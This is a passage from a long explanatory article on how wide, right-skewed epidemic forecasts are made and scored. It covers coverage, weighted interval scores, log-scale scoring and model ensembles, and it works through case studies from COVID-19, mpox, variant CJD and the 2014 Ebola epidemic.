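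Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, criticized the forecasts on different grounds, citing outcomes far below the predicted figures. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Forecasts for the 2009 swine flu ranged from 3,100 to 65,000 deaths in the UK, and 457 people died. A table in the first version of their essay compares a warning that New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds with the 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April 2020.

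The New York comparison is weaker evidence than the other two. "Up to 140,000" was an upper figure, and the state had imposed restrictions to avoid reaching it. As the bed example shows, empty beds don't prove that preparing them was wrong. The swine flu forecast is a clearer failure because the outcome fell below its entire range.

Other evaluations found errors in both directions. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) found that 140 British experts surveyed in April 2020 substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would become by the end of the year. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same, although the comparison used percentage errors, which favor low forecasts. But *Predictive performance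 of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that several global models had a median error of only about 10% six weeks ahead. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* also found the best models quite accurate, but 16 of 22 models understated their uncertainty. The claim that "forecasting has failed" is therefore too sweeping, though the complaint about overconfidence is well supported.

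Ioannidis and colleagues also accused Cirillo and Taleb of selection bias, because historical records include famous epidemics but omit the millions of outbreaks that killed a few people. Taleb and colleagues replied that they had deliberately studied only large epidemics, and that the estimated tail stayed much the same when they randomly removed some epidemics from the data.

The two sides are partly discussing different quantities. Adding 10,000 outbreaks with a handful of deaths each would cut the mean from 4.9 million to about 35,000 without changing the tail above 200,000 deaths. Omitting these small outbreaks therefore does little harm to the estimate of α, but it greatly affects any estimate of how likely a newly detected outbreak is to end up in that tail.

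Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, makes the more damaging criticism that the collection also lacks large epidemics, including ten in Spain that each killed more than 10,000 people. Removing recorded epidemics at random cannot correct for those that were never in the data. Corral found that a lognormal distribution cut off below 1,000 deaths fits all 72 epidemics well, and that data simulated from it pass the same tests that Cirillo and Taleb used as evidence for a power law. The population limit makes almost no difference to this comparison, since it changes even the largest death toll, the Black Death's, by less than 1%.

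Corral's result removes the evidence for an infinite mean, but the risk remains enormous. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, he calculated an expected final death toll of 21 million from the average of the 18 such epidemics in the data, 109 million from the fitted lognormal, and infinity from a power law with α below 1. The mean is a poor basis for a decision when it varies this much between distributions that fit the data about equally well.

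The two sides hardly disagree about point forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues write that serious modellers would never summarize a skewed distribution with a single point, and they recommend using the full predictive distribution. Taleb and colleagues doubt that the full distribution is enough, because small errors in the probability of an extreme outcome can mean large errors in the expected damage. They also see little use in threshold probabilities for managing risk, because these omit how far beyond the threshold the outcome may go.

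Insurers instead use the expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10% of outcomes in the invented forecast, it is about 9,100 cases. But the expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is, and Gneiting proves that no scoring method can reliably reward forecasters for reporting it correctly if it is the only number they report.

The main disagreement is over how much harm intervention does. Taleb and colleagues argue that stopping an epidemic early does far less harm than suffering it, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when averages are unreliable. Ioannidis and colleagues accept drastic measures at the start, when tens of millions of deaths seem possible, but want governments to reconsider as data arrive. They warn that long lockdowns can also cause deaths, for example by disrupting tuberculosis treatment and measles vaccination, and that planners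 should consider extreme outcomes for these harms too.

"Prepare for the worst case" does not identify a number unless planners also decide how unlikely an event has to be before they may ignore it. In the invented forecast, the total has a 0.1% chance of exceeding 37,700 cases and a 0.001% chance of exceeding 150,000. Under the newsvendor rule, preparing for 37,700 cases makes sense only if falling short by one case is 999 times as costly as preparing for one too many.

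## How can a very wide, skewed forecast be tested?

Suppose the invented outbreak reaches 4,000 cases after three months. This outcome lies inside the interval from 100 to 10,000, but it would also lie inside an interval from 10 to 100,000, and one outcome inside the interval is weak evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated rather than overconfident. If an overconfident forecaster's 95% intervals contain only half of the outcomes, an outcome inside the interval is only 1.9 times as likely for a well-calibrated forecaster as for the overconfident one (95% against 50%). An outcome outside the interval would be stronger evidence, because it is ten times as likely for the overconfident forecaster (50% against 5%).

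### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. A forecaster is calibrated if the 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in the long run, the 50% intervals contain half, and so on for every other level.

Measuring the coverage of 95% intervals takes many forecasts. In 20 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster will miss once on average, meaning that one outcome falls outside its interval. A forecaster whose intervals cover only 85% of outcomes still has an 18% chance of missing at most once. In 100 forecasts, that forecaster has only a 0.2% chance of missing five times or fewer.

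These figures hold only if the forecasts are independent, which they rarely are. If a new variant surprises a forecaster in one US state, it will probably do so in the other 49 that week, so 50 misses may count as only one independent miss. For a three-month forecast of a new outbreak, there may be only one outcome in several years. The forecaster then has to test the method on past outbreaks, simulated outbreaks or shorter horizons, and the results may not carry over.

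Half of the outcomes should also lie above the median, but the misses above it are much larger. If the invented forecast is exactly right, outcomes above its median of 1,000 exceed it by about 2,500 cases on average, while outcomes below fall short by only about 520. The average outcome is therefore about 1,000 cases above the median. Someone could easily mistake this difference for bias, so it is safer to count the outcomes on each side. The 17 of 20 Austrian outcomes above the median are strong evidence of bias, since calibrated, independent forecasts would produce 17 or more only about 0.1% of the time.

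A fair test has to penalize intervals for being wide as well as for missing the outcome, because useless forecasts can still have good coverage. A forecaster could give a range from zero to the world population 19 times out of 20 and an impossible range the other time, and achieve exactly 95% coverage.

### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) does both. For one central interval from l to u that leaves out a share α of the probability, the interval score is

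interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each case outside the interval costs 40 points, compared with 4 points for a 50% interval. Bracher and colleagues combine K such intervals with the median m. If y is the outcome, then

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score) / (K + ½)

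Lower scores are better. An interval score multiplied by α/2 has a penalty of α/2 points for each case of interval width, plus one point for each case by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

The invented forecast has a 50% interval from about 450 to 2,200 and a 95% interval from 100 to 10,000. If 10,000 people fall ill, the calculation is:

- half the absolute error: ½ × 9,000 = 4,500
- widths: 0.25 × 1,750 + 0.025 × 9,900 = 685
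- distance outside the 50% interval: 7,800
- distance outside the 95% interval: 0
- WIS = 12,985 / 2.5 = 5,194

The next table compares this forecast with a narrower one with the same median, a 50% interval from 790 to 1,270, and a 95% interval from 500 to 2,000. The last two columns show the same calculation using the natural logarithms of the outcome and every number in the forecast.

| Outcome | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast | Wide, log scale | Narrow, log scale |
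|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 594 | 679 | 1.27 | 1.99 |
| 500 | 374 | 279 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 274 | 63 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 474 | 555 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 5,194 | 8,555 | 1.27 | 1.99 |

The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one only when the outcome is close to the median, so a single score is as poor a test as a single hit. WIS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe. This follows from the bed-ordering rule, because WIS penalizes each quantile as if it were a bed order with its own ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost.

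Proper scores can still rank two forecasts differently. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 cases and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that each forecast assigned to the outcome, so it ranks the first forecast higher because of its slightly heavier tail. WIS ranks the second higher because its quantiles are closer to 190. The second scores 88.9 and the first 105.3, where lower is better, according to the corrected figures in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). A hospital that had prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first. But the logarithmic score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would do serious harm.

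### Scoring on a log scale

With a median of 1,000, outcomes of 100 and 10,000 give absolute errors of 900 and 9,000. In natural logs, both errors are 2.30. The two outcomes are equally extreme under the wide forecast, which puts 2.5% of its probability below 100 and 2.5% above 10,000. On the ordinary scale, however, its penalty is almost nine times as large for the higher outcome.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that forecasters should also score the logarithms of counts, partly because epidemics grow exponentially. In the invented outbreak, an outcome of either 100 or 10,000 cases would mean the forecaster misjudged the daily growth rate by 2.56 percentage points, and the error in logs is this number times 90 days. On the ordinary scale, the penalty for underestimating growth by this much is ten times the penalty for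 overestimating it by the same amount.

Scores on the log scale also approximate relative errors, which are easier to compare between a small country and a large one. On the ordinary scale, large outbreaks dominate any average. A perfect forecaster with the invented distribution would average about 1,180, and one with a median of 10,000 and the same F would average about 11,800. On the log scale, both would average 0.66. These are values of the continuous ranked probability score, which WIS approximates when there are many intervals.

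Bosse and colleagues compared scores with and without a log transformation, using forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models for 32 European countries from March 2021 to December 2022. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, when the median was ten times as high, the weighted interval score (WIS) was about 7.5 times as high. After the log transformation, the expected score for a median of 10 cases was only about twice that for a median of 100,000.

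Scoring the forecasts in logs instead of on the ordinary scale mostly preserved the models' order on any single forecast but changed their average scores considerably. It reduced the large penalty for predicting continued growth after a peak and increased the penalty for missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low. The ILM-EKF model moved up in the rankings for case forecasts because its overshoots counted for less. The ensemble, which combines the models' forecasts, came first on both scales.

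The simple baseline model did worse on the log scale because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count. This makes the logged forecast finite but may leave it extremely wide. For example, a forecast of new cases might have a median of 900 and an interval from 0 to 9,900. After adding 1 and taking logs, the median is 6.8 above the lower bound and only 2.4 below the upper, so most of the width comes from the difference between no cases and a few hundred. Adding 10 instead of 1 reduces the 6.8 to 4.5. The choice of constant is partly arbitrary, and it matters most for forecasts in which the outbreak may die out.

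Cumulative totals cause the opposite problem, because a log score for the total can hide most of an error in the forecast of new cases. If 900 people have already fallen ill and the forecaster expects 100 new cases but 1,000 occur, the error in natural logs is 2.30 for new cases and only 0.64 for the total.

Forecasters have to take logs of the forecast and the outcome before scoring, because taking the log of the finished score instead makes it improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster scored the wrong way did best by reporting a σ of 0.9 when the true value was 1, so this mistake would reward overconfidence.

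Ordinary-scale scores remain useful because the number of beds needed depends on the absolute number of cases. An error of 90,000 cases matters far more for planning beds than an error of 90, even if both forecasts were wrong by a factor of ten. Bracher and colleagues consider it an advantage that WIS gives more weight to places and times with many cases. But the log scale is more suitable if a ministry cares most about early warning. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both scales and asking decision-makers which errors matter to them.

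### Wide intervals can still be too narrow

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of such intervals, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the one-week-ahead ensemble intervals for states and territories missed the observed count more than half the time.

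Only one of the models, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% for the nation, the states and the counties. Some others had coverage as low as 23%. No model's central 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes. Repeated failures led CDC to stop posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the outcome was outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

Even LNQ-ens1 is hard to judge, because its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The 9.7 million forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because about 97% were for counties, many of which went through the same waves at roughly the same time. The study measures coverage in those waves precisely, but it provides much less evidence about how forecasts would perform in a wave with a different cause.

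The baseline model was very simple: it used last week's count as its median and based its uncertainty on past changes. Although it never predicted growth or decline, it outperformed most teams when cases were rising or falling, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider intervals. Only seven of 22 teams beat it overall at state level.

Some arithmetic shows how much wider the intervals might have needed to be. Suppose the forecast errors are normal in logs and centered on the median. An interval with 50% coverage then extends 0.67 standard deviations from the median instead of 1.96, so a true 95% interval would have to be 2.9 times as wide on a log scale. In place of 667 to 1,500 around a median of 1,000, the forecaster should have given about 310 to 3,250. If the invented forecast were equally overconfident, its proper interval would run from about one case to 800,000. (In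 the US waves, most teams predicted too few cases during growth, so a higher median would have solved part of the problem.)

Forecasts of deaths were overconfident too. Picard and Osthus (2022), in *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models*, checked 20 models that predicted cumulative COVID-19 deaths in US states one week ahead, with about 2,000 forecasts per model. Outcomes typically fell outside the widest intervals three to ten times as often as they should have. At that rate, a 95% interval covers only 50% to 85% of outcomes. Models with narrow intervals were no more accurate than models with wide ones, so readers could not have used width to choose between them.

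Picard and Osthus blame overly narrow intervals on how people build models. Modelers try one version, compare it with the data and adjust it, but then calculate the interval as if they had always known the final version. Experts also tend to give too narrow a range for a model's inputs, and nobody has enough experience to know the full range of possible public behavior. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2014) used simulated epidemics to show that fitting a model to cumulative counts also makes confidence intervals for R0 far too narrow. Underestimating the variation in counts has a similar effect. If weekly counts vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 33, a model that assumes Poisson variation, with a standard deviation of 10, will give intervals less than a third as wide as they should be.

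Picard and Osthus propose widening new intervals according to how far recent outcomes fell into the tails of earlier forecasts. This requires that outcomes arrive steadily and that forecast errors don't change character too quickly. The errors do change too quickly when a new wave starts, and a new outbreak usually has too few past outcomes to adjust a three-month forecast this way.

Overconfidence has continued since the COVID-19 emergency, but not in every forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that the ensemble's 95% intervals for US influenza admissions covered 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and 86% and 78% in the second. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* tested a new method on US COVID-19 data and found coverage close to the stated levels,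 though slightly too low for intervals of 80% and above. Schienle (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that real-time forecasts were well calibrated overall, although familiar winter diseases are an easier test than a new virus. Many of the German models also predicted the peak too early, for example in late January instead of mid-February for severe infections.

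### Did the mpox forecasters intend such long tails?

People can produce very skewed forecasts without a model. When mpox spread to many new countries in 2022, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, for *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*. Participants drew a probability curve by moving sliders, which used a logarithmic scale for total cases in Europe, the United States and Canada, and a linear scale for the numbers of countries and US states with cases.

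The forecasts made on the log scale were strongly right-skewed when converted to ordinary numbers, while the others had little skew. The platform's default curve, a symmetric logistic distribution, makes this skew almost inevitable for log-scale forecasts. Someone who centers the curve on 1,000 cases and stretches the 95% interval from 100 to 10,000 sees a peak at 1,000, but on an ordinary scale the same forecast peaks at about 400 and has a mean of about 2,150. A participant who understood logarithms might well have wanted this, but one who thought 1,000 was the most likely number would have submitted a forecast they didn't intend.

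Part of the skew probably reflected real uncertainty. The outbreak was already unusual, nobody knew how fast it would grow, and uncertainty about growth produces this kind of skew. The skew was also greater at longer horizons, as expected if growth is uncertain, but participants could have produced the same pattern by widening their distributions for later dates without thinking about growth.

Other results suggest that the format did distort the forecasts. The intervals hardly narrowed as the deadline approached. One week before the deadline for the Canadian question, the 10% quantile of the combined forecast was 38 cases, although Canada had already recorded 260. Few participants can have expected the total to fall that far. One participant complained that about 35% of the group's probability was on impossible numbers. Some of that probability was there because the platform did not allow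 anyone to give a range zero probability. A few people may also have left an old forecast in place or expected corrections to the data.

The long tails seem to have helped the scores. Most people's medians were too low, but the combined forecast gave enough probability to large outbreaks to beat three simple models on WIS at horizons of two to eight weeks. One week ahead, a model that assumed no trend did better. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that the log scale may have improved the scores of forecasts whose central values were wrong. Their regression does not establish this, because it estimated a WIS improvement of 0.21 with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 0.48 to a loss of 0.08.

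The study can't separate the effect of the question format from that of the subject either. All the log-scale questions were about cases, which could grow many times over, while the ordinary-scale questions had natural upper limits, such as the 50 US states. Some difference in skew would have been reasonable even if every question had used the same scale. McAndrew and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants misunderstood the scale, and they call for an experiment that randomly assigns people to one scale or the other for the same question. Until someone runs it, the skew in these forecasts is weak evidence about what the participants believed. A good score would not show that they intended the long tail, since an accidental one can contain the outcome just as well.

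### Combining models without losing the tail

The combined mpox forecast was an equal mixture of every forecaster's curve, so its width reflected disagreement between forecasters as well as each one's own uncertainty. Epidemiologists often combine models by taking the median of their forecasts at each quantile level instead, which can remove the long tail. The US COVID-19 ensemble worked this way in the period that Lopez and colleagues evaluated.

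Suppose three models all have a median of 1,000 cases. Two have a 95% interval from 500 to 2,000, and the third has one from 50 to 20,000. If the forecaster combines them by taking the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds, the interval is 500 to 2,000, and the third model has no effect on it. If the forecaster instead pools equal numbers of simulated outbreaks from each model, the 95% interval runs from about 110 to 9,000. The combined median is 1,000 with either method, but it lies 33% of the way up the first interval and only 10% of the way up the second.

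*Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on real projections. In July 2022, five teams simulated COVID-19 in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain for up to a year ahead under four scenarios. Most teams contributed 100 trajectories, or simulated week-by-week courses of the epidemic, for each outcome and scenario. Pooling the trajectories kept the right skew, while taking the median of the models' quantiles lost much of it.

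In an earlier version of the paper *Characterising information loss due to aggregating epidemic model outputs*, the upper end of the 98% interval for Spain averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when the team pooled trajectories and 173 when they combined quantiles. The medians were almost the same. Only three models covered each outcome, as in the example above, so taking the median of their quantiles always excluded the highest upper bound.

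A forecaster who has only quantiles can still keep the tail by combining the models in a linear opinion pool, which averages the probabilities they assign to each outcome instead of averaging their quantiles. Sherratt and colleagues reconstructed each model's distribution from its quantiles, pooled the distributions and got nearly the same ensemble as from the trajectories.

However, quantiles for separate weeks lose other information. The 97.5% quantiles for October and November may come from different simulated epidemics, so adding them does not give the 97.5% quantile of the two-month total. With trajectories, the team could total each simulated epidemic separately, and found that 10% of them exceeded the previous year's total. They could also give less weight to trajectories that had already diverged from the reported data, which allows some testing of a year-long projection before the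 year is over.

A wider ensemble is not necessarily better. If the third model in the example has a programming error, taking the median protects the forecast from it, while pooling gives the faulty model a third of the weight. Pooling makes more sense when the models represent different views of the epidemic that could each be right. Where there are many past forecasts, coverage and WIS can help forecasters choose between the methods. Very large outbreaks are rare, so there are few outcomes to test against, and the forecaster has to judge whether the long-tailed model is plausible.

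## How did the wide forecasts for variant CJD and for Ebola in 2014 turn out?

Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people can get from eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The UK government announced a possible link between BSE and vCJD in 1996. By then, about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the human food supply in Great Britain, according to *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2002). Millions of people had eaten British beef in those years, but only 13 had died of vCJD by the end of 1996.

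### Why early deaths could not settle the size of the epidemic

The incubation period of vCJD is long, so the first deaths were only among the people who fell ill fastest. Modellers tried to work out the number of infections by back-calculation, a method first used for AIDS. In its simplest form,

c(u) = ∫₀ᵘ f(u − t) × I(t) dt

where c(u) is the number of cases at time u, I(t) is the number of new infections at time t, and f is the probability density of the incubation period. The integral adds up all past infections whose incubation period ends at time u. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third. For cattle, feeding experiments gave a rough incubation period, so the team could estimate infections from cases. For people, they knew only the cases and roughly when the public had eaten infected beef.

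Suppose 100 people have died so far. That count is consistent with 1,000 infections if one in ten infected people has had time to fall ill and die, and with a million if only one in 10,000 has.

D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, found that the data were compatible with between a few hundred and several million infections. If there were millions, the mean incubation period had to be far longer than a human life. Most infected people would then die of something else before developing the disease, so the epidemic would cause several thousand cases at most.

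Researchers also didn't know how easily the infection passed from cattle to people, or how many people were susceptible. Every patient with a genetic test result had the same version of the prion protein gene, called MM, which about 40% of the population shares. Everyone else might be resistant, or might take longer to fall ill.

### How the upper bound fell from 136,000 to 540

Ghani, Ferguson, Donnelly and Anderson had modelled vCJD since the late 1990s by trying many combinations of assumptions. In August 2000, after trying more than five million combinations, they reported that the deaths so far were consistent with between 63 and 136,000 cases (HUM-MOLGEN, *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality*, 2000). This range did not show how probable the largest epidemics were.

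*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports 178 UK cases so far and none since a death in 2016. That total is 0.1% of the way up the range forecast in 2000, or 14% of the way up on a log scale.

The upper bound fell quickly over the next three years. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) compared its new 95% prediction interval with the previous two. The last column below gives the roughly 174 cases that infected beef has caused in people with the MM genotype, minus the deaths up to each date.

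| Data up to the end of | Deaths that year | Upper bound for future deaths | Deaths since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28 | about 50,000 | about 90 |
| 2001 | 20 | about 7,000 | about 70 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 | about 53 |

The upper bound fell from more than 500 times the eventual number of deaths to 100 times, and then to 10 times. Ghani and colleagues attribute the reduction entirely to two years of falling deaths and the stable ages of the patients. The public's exposure to BSE had peaked around 1989. A huge epidemic was possible only if most incubation periods were much longer than a decade, in which case deaths should have kept rising. With data up to 2001, the team could not usefully estimate the mean incubation period. One more year of data gave an estimate of 12.6 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 35.

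The 2003 forecasts were still very skewed over the long term:

| Future deaths | Best estimate | 95% prediction interval | Position of the estimate | Position on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next two years | 20 | 3 to 70 | 25% | 60% |
| Next five years | 40 | 8 to 138 | 25% | 57% |
| Until 2080 | 40 | 9 to 540 | 6% | 36% |
| Until 2080, with appendix survey | 100 | 10 to 2,600 | 3% | 41% |

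The best estimates are the values that fit the data best (maximum likelihood estimates), so they may differ from the medians. Extending the forecast from the next five years to 2080 left the best estimate at 40 and raised the lower bound by one, but quadrupled the upper bound. Under the model, the epidemic was probably nearly over, but the upper bound rose because many people might have had very long incubation periods.

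The last row includes a survey of stored appendix tissue, in which one of 8,318 samples contained the abnormal protein. This implied 120 infections per million people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 892. In a population of 60 million, that would be about 7,200 infections, with an interval from 30 to 53,500. The combined estimate fell between the small epidemic that best fitted the deaths and the larger one that best fitted the survey.

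About 53 people in the group that the forecast covered have died since 2002. Both long-term intervals contain this number, which is close to the best estimate based on deaths alone and far below both upper bounds.

Two years earlier, a rival team, Valleron, Boelle and colleagues, had made a more confident forecast. In *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics* (2001), they predicted 205 cases in total, with an upper 95% limit of 403. Simon Cousens, one of d'Aignaux's co-authors, was surprised that anyone could be so certain, according to Innovations Report's *BSE’s epidemic proportions*.

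Valleron's team came close to the actual total, but this doesn't show that their confidence was justified. They had assumed that all infections occurred between 1980 and 1989, that susceptibility fell exponentially after age 15, and that incubation periods were lognormal. They also probably overestimated the mean incubation period, one of the main quantities behind their forecast. Their 95% interval was 12.4 to 23.2 years, but Roberts and colleagues later estimated 12.1 years from the whole epidemic in people with the MM genotype.

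### A wide interval that was still too high

By 2010 the concern was a second wave, caused by blood transfusions or by long incubation periods in people without the MM genotype. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) forecast a median of 390 further cases by 2179, with a 95% credible interval from 84 to 3,000. The median is 10% of the way up the interval on a linear scale and 43% on a log scale.

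The UK has had at most 11 cases since then. The forecast has more than 150 years to run, but even the deliberately pessimistic scenario from Roberts and colleagues adds 65 cases, which would bring the total to 76, still below the lower bound. Their main model gives a 48% probability of no further cases and a 25% probability of exactly one, so the median is 1, while the mean is 2.7.

The 2010 forecast was wrong mainly about transfusions, which accounted for most of its median. The data could not determine seven of the model's fourteen parameters, including the probability that infected blood transmits the disease and the share of infected people who never fall ill. Garske and Ghani gave these parameters uniform priors over wide ranges, usually from 0 to 1. They also fitted the model to an appendix survey with three positive samples and left out a tonsil survey whose main test had found none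 in 85,000. They did this on the advice of a government committee that wanted the most cautious figure for managing risk. This caution, though it can be sensible in a safety assessment, probably raised the whole distribution, including the lower bound.

### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, when the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was growing fast, CDC published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. It projected cases for Liberia and Sierra Leone but not for Guinea, the third badly affected country.

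The team used a spreadsheet model that sorts patients into three groups: those in hospitals or treatment units, those at home with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home without effective isolation. On average, each patient in the first two groups infects fewer than one other person. The team adjusted the size of the groups, the transmission risks and the number of imported cases until they judged by eye that the model's curve matched the reported cases.

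To correct for unreported cases, they calculated how many hospital beds Ebola patients should have been using on 28 August and compared this with experts' estimates of the beds actually in use. The comparison, made for Liberia, gave a correction factor of about 2.5. They applied it to both countries and warned that it could change considerably over time.

| Date | Projected cases, as reported | Projected cases, corrected |
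|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2014 | 8,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | 1.4 million |

These figures assume no further interventions or changes in people's behavior. The columns differ only in the correction for unreported cases, so the figures are not the ends of a probability interval. The team gave no interval for the growth rate, which strongly affects the forecast. Going from 8,000 to 550,000 cases in 112 days means doubling about every 18 days, whereas doubling every 30 days would have led to only about 106,000 cases.

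The paper also has scenarios with more control. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated at home by late December, the epidemic would almost have ended by 20 January. In a second set of scenarios, the share of patients in treatment units rises from 10% to 70% over 90 days:

| Start of the increase | Highest number of new cases a day, uncorrected |
|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 |
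| 23 October | 4,178 |
| 22 November | 10,184 (on 20 January, the last day modelled) |

The epidemic ended in 2016 with about 28,600 reported cases across the three countries. The uncorrected projection of 550,000 was 19 times that total. People often compare the total with the corrected projection of 1.4 million, which is 49 times as large, but that comparison mixes reported cases with corrected ones.

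Even this ratio doesn't measure forecast error, because the projection assumed no further control of the epidemic. But governments sent money and staff, and communities changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Nobody can observe how many cases there would have been otherwise, so the projection can't be evaluated with a score such as WIS.

Parts of a scenario can still be tested. In the first two weeks after the last data used, before much could change, the model was about 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. These small errors support the short-term growth rates but not their continuation until January. Critics can also ask whether the assumed conditions were ever likely. The Lofa County simulations produced far too many cases when they left out changes in behavior, even with the actual treatment units included. Meltzer and colleagues suggested limiting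 projections to about three months, but theirs ran for almost five. They also wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" once countries carried out the planned measures.

News coverage obscured much of this. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* had "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January" in its headline, although the article explained that this was a worst case and that CDC's director doubted it would happen. Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, also called it a worst-case scenario, but reported that cases "could range between" 550,000 and 1.4 million. That wording made two versions of one scenario look like the lower and upper bounds of a forecast. CDC had stated the conditions clearly in its *Questions and Answers*.

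### Weekly forecasts in Sierra Leone

Shorter-term forecasts from the same epidemic can be scored. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019), Funk, Camacho and colleagues evaluated forecasts for Western Area, one of the worst affected parts of Sierra Leone. They had begun publishing forecasts in November 2014, but the evaluation included model fits going back to August. The local epidemic lasted 27 weeks, which gave 24 forecasts for one week ahead and 21 for four weeks ahead.

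In their model, the transmission rate varied randomly from day to day up to the forecast date. They then compared 16 ways of projecting the model forward, for example with a constant or changing rate. To check calibration, they found where each outcome fell in its predictive distribution and tested whether the outcomes were spread evenly across the quantiles. They treated a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of poor calibration and 0.01 or less as good evidence of it.

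The table below gives the results for the best version. Its last column converts the team's measure of bias into the average percentile at which outcomes fell, which would be the 50th for an unbiased forecast.

| Weeks ahead | p-value for calibration | Average percentile of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 44th |
| 2 | 0.14 | 40th |
| 3 | 0.03 | 35th |
| 4 | below 0.01 | 30th |

The forecasts were therefore usable for a week or two, and after that they were increasingly too high. Even the good results need some caution, because a test on about two dozen outcomes can easily miss poor calibration and the team picked the best of 16 versions afterwards, although the ranking was clear from early on. The version they published during the epidemic showed signs of poor calibration even one week ahead. At three weeks ahead, a simple model based only on recent case counts had a smaller average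 error than the best version (73 cases against 93).

Funk and colleagues give two reasons for the overestimates. They modelled the logarithm of the transmission rate, which skews the rate itself and allows very high values. They also assumed no trend in transmission, but it was falling as more isolation beds opened and people became more careful. The missing trend is probably the more important reason, because skew alone would leave only half of the outcomes below the median.

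### Were the upper bounds needlessly alarming?

The range published in 2000 "triggered alarm", according to an Agence France-Presse report (Ingham, 2003), and some coverage made it sound more alarming than it was. In 2001, *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*, in Infection Control Today, reported that epidemiologists had estimated a death toll "closer to 136,000", presenting the upper end of the range as the estimate. Gilbert (2003), in *Findings*, made the opposite error, reporting a prediction of "between 40 and 100" deaths, which combined the two best estimates into a range and omitted the upper bounds of 540 and 2,600.

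Roberts and colleagues call earlier models "overly pessimistic" and point out that precautions also have drawbacks. Disposable instruments for tonsil operations, which some health services introduced to prevent prion transmission, may have caused more complications than reusable ones. The ban on British plasma reduced the supply of antibody treatments, and the UK began to lift it only in the 2020s.

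But in July 2000, a UK advisory committee found that cases were rising by 20% to 30% a year and considered it too early to forecast the epidemic's final size, according to The Scientist's *Human mad cow disease rising*. If annual deaths had grown by 25% a year from 28 in 2000, there would have been about 260 in 2010 alone, and no data available in 2000 could rule this out. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a 2017 review, suggests that the epidemic may have stayed small because BSE does not pass easily from cattle to people, but researchers could infer that only after deaths had peaked.

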